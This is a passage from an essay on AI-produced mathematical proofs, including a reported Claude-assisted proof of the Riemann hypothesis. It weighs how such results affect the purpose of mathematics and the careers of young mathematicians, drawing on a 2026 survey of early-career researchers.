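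The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He published 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof and confirmed that the code states the right problem. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

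According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute told the BBC that it had not decided whether to pay the million dollars it offers for a proof.

### Whether understanding is still a human job

Klainerman argues that such results don't make mathematicians obsolete, because the main purpose of mathematics has always been to find concepts that explain why things are true, not to prove theorems. His best example comes from the 1820s and 1830s. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra.

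By that standard, the Navier–Stokes result is modest. Klainerman expects that the strange flows it constructs are unstable and says we learn little about real fluids from them. He would judge his own work the same way. He and his colleagues have proved that certain black holes are stable, in papers totaling more than two thousand pages, and he can think of no goal more important than a shorter proof that shows why they are stable.

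He also calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise the young, though a demoralising forecast can still be correct. Tsimerman replies to people who think machines will never build theories that others said machines would never solve contest problems, and then that they would never do research, and were wrong each time. That record doesn't prove that machines will invent the next Galois theory, but a profession would be taking a risk if it based its future on the claim that they can't.

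However, although one proof of a theorem is enough for everybody, each person has to understand it for herself. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. A student who finally sees why Galois was right has gained an understanding that no machine could gain for her, even though millions of people reached it before her.

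She has gained something closer to the contemplation that Bostrom describes than to a purpose, because she has added nothing to what humanity knows. Mathematicians can still add to it for now, because the Riemann proof is unreadable and somebody has to work out what it means. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks what the goals of mathematical research are once machines can do research-level work. In a passage that McBurnett quotes, he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". That work will remain useful until machines can explain their proofs better than people can.

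Mathematicians could also treat their subject as a sport. Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician quoted in The Week, thinks the AI proof has as little to do with mathematics as flying a helicopter to the top of Everest does with mountaineering. But Woit (2026), in *Requiem for a Field?*, doubts that mathematics can follow chess, where contests between humans survived. He expects something more like a tournament in which everyone consults a program and some don't admit it. Funding is another obstacle, which chess players didn't face because they never had to promise their sponsors new knowledge. The mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone would justify paying for a university department if machines advance knowledge faster and more cheaply.

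### What young mathematicians say

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. The three are at MIT and had meant to question only their own department, but the survey spread to almost 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The survey drew 268 anonymous responses, all from before the Riemann proof.

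The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70 percent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9 percent said more likely. Much of this is about jobs. About 76 percent thought AI would make it harder to find a permanent university post, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi news report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, which also gives the figures that follow. But a similar share said AI had made them less willing to struggle with hard problems, and just as many said they would not be happy if it solved a problem they had worked on for months or years. About 59 percent worried about whether mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career for them in ten years.

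People who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the survey and pass it on, so the true shares may be lower. Intentions also change, and the respondents answered during an unusual few months.

The answer about solved problems is the most revealing because it suggests that obedient machines would harm curiosity-driven work more than work that relieves suffering. Lederman's good doctor would welcome a cure that somebody else had found, since she would still get what she wanted most, and most of us would think badly of a doctor who was sorry to see it. A mathematician can admit that she wanted to solve a conjecture herself, because nobody dies while it stays open, and she loses that chance when she reads the answer.

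Not everyone reacts this way. Alpöge, who had more reason than most to feel overtaken, wrote of losing "a principal guiding light" but also of a dawn across science, in a statement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Bessis (2026), who left research more than fifteen years ago, writes in *Beyond the theorem economy* that many younger mathematicians are joining the AI companies and that he would probably do the same in their place. But that option is open only to a few hundred gifted people during a transition, and it would not last long if machines took over AI research too.

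Mathematicians have also experienced some loss of control, which the unemployed of Marienthal and chess players don't illustrate very well. They can still vote, but they had little say in how AI entered their subject. NPR reports that in September, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between the AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and publish new results. It said the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed.
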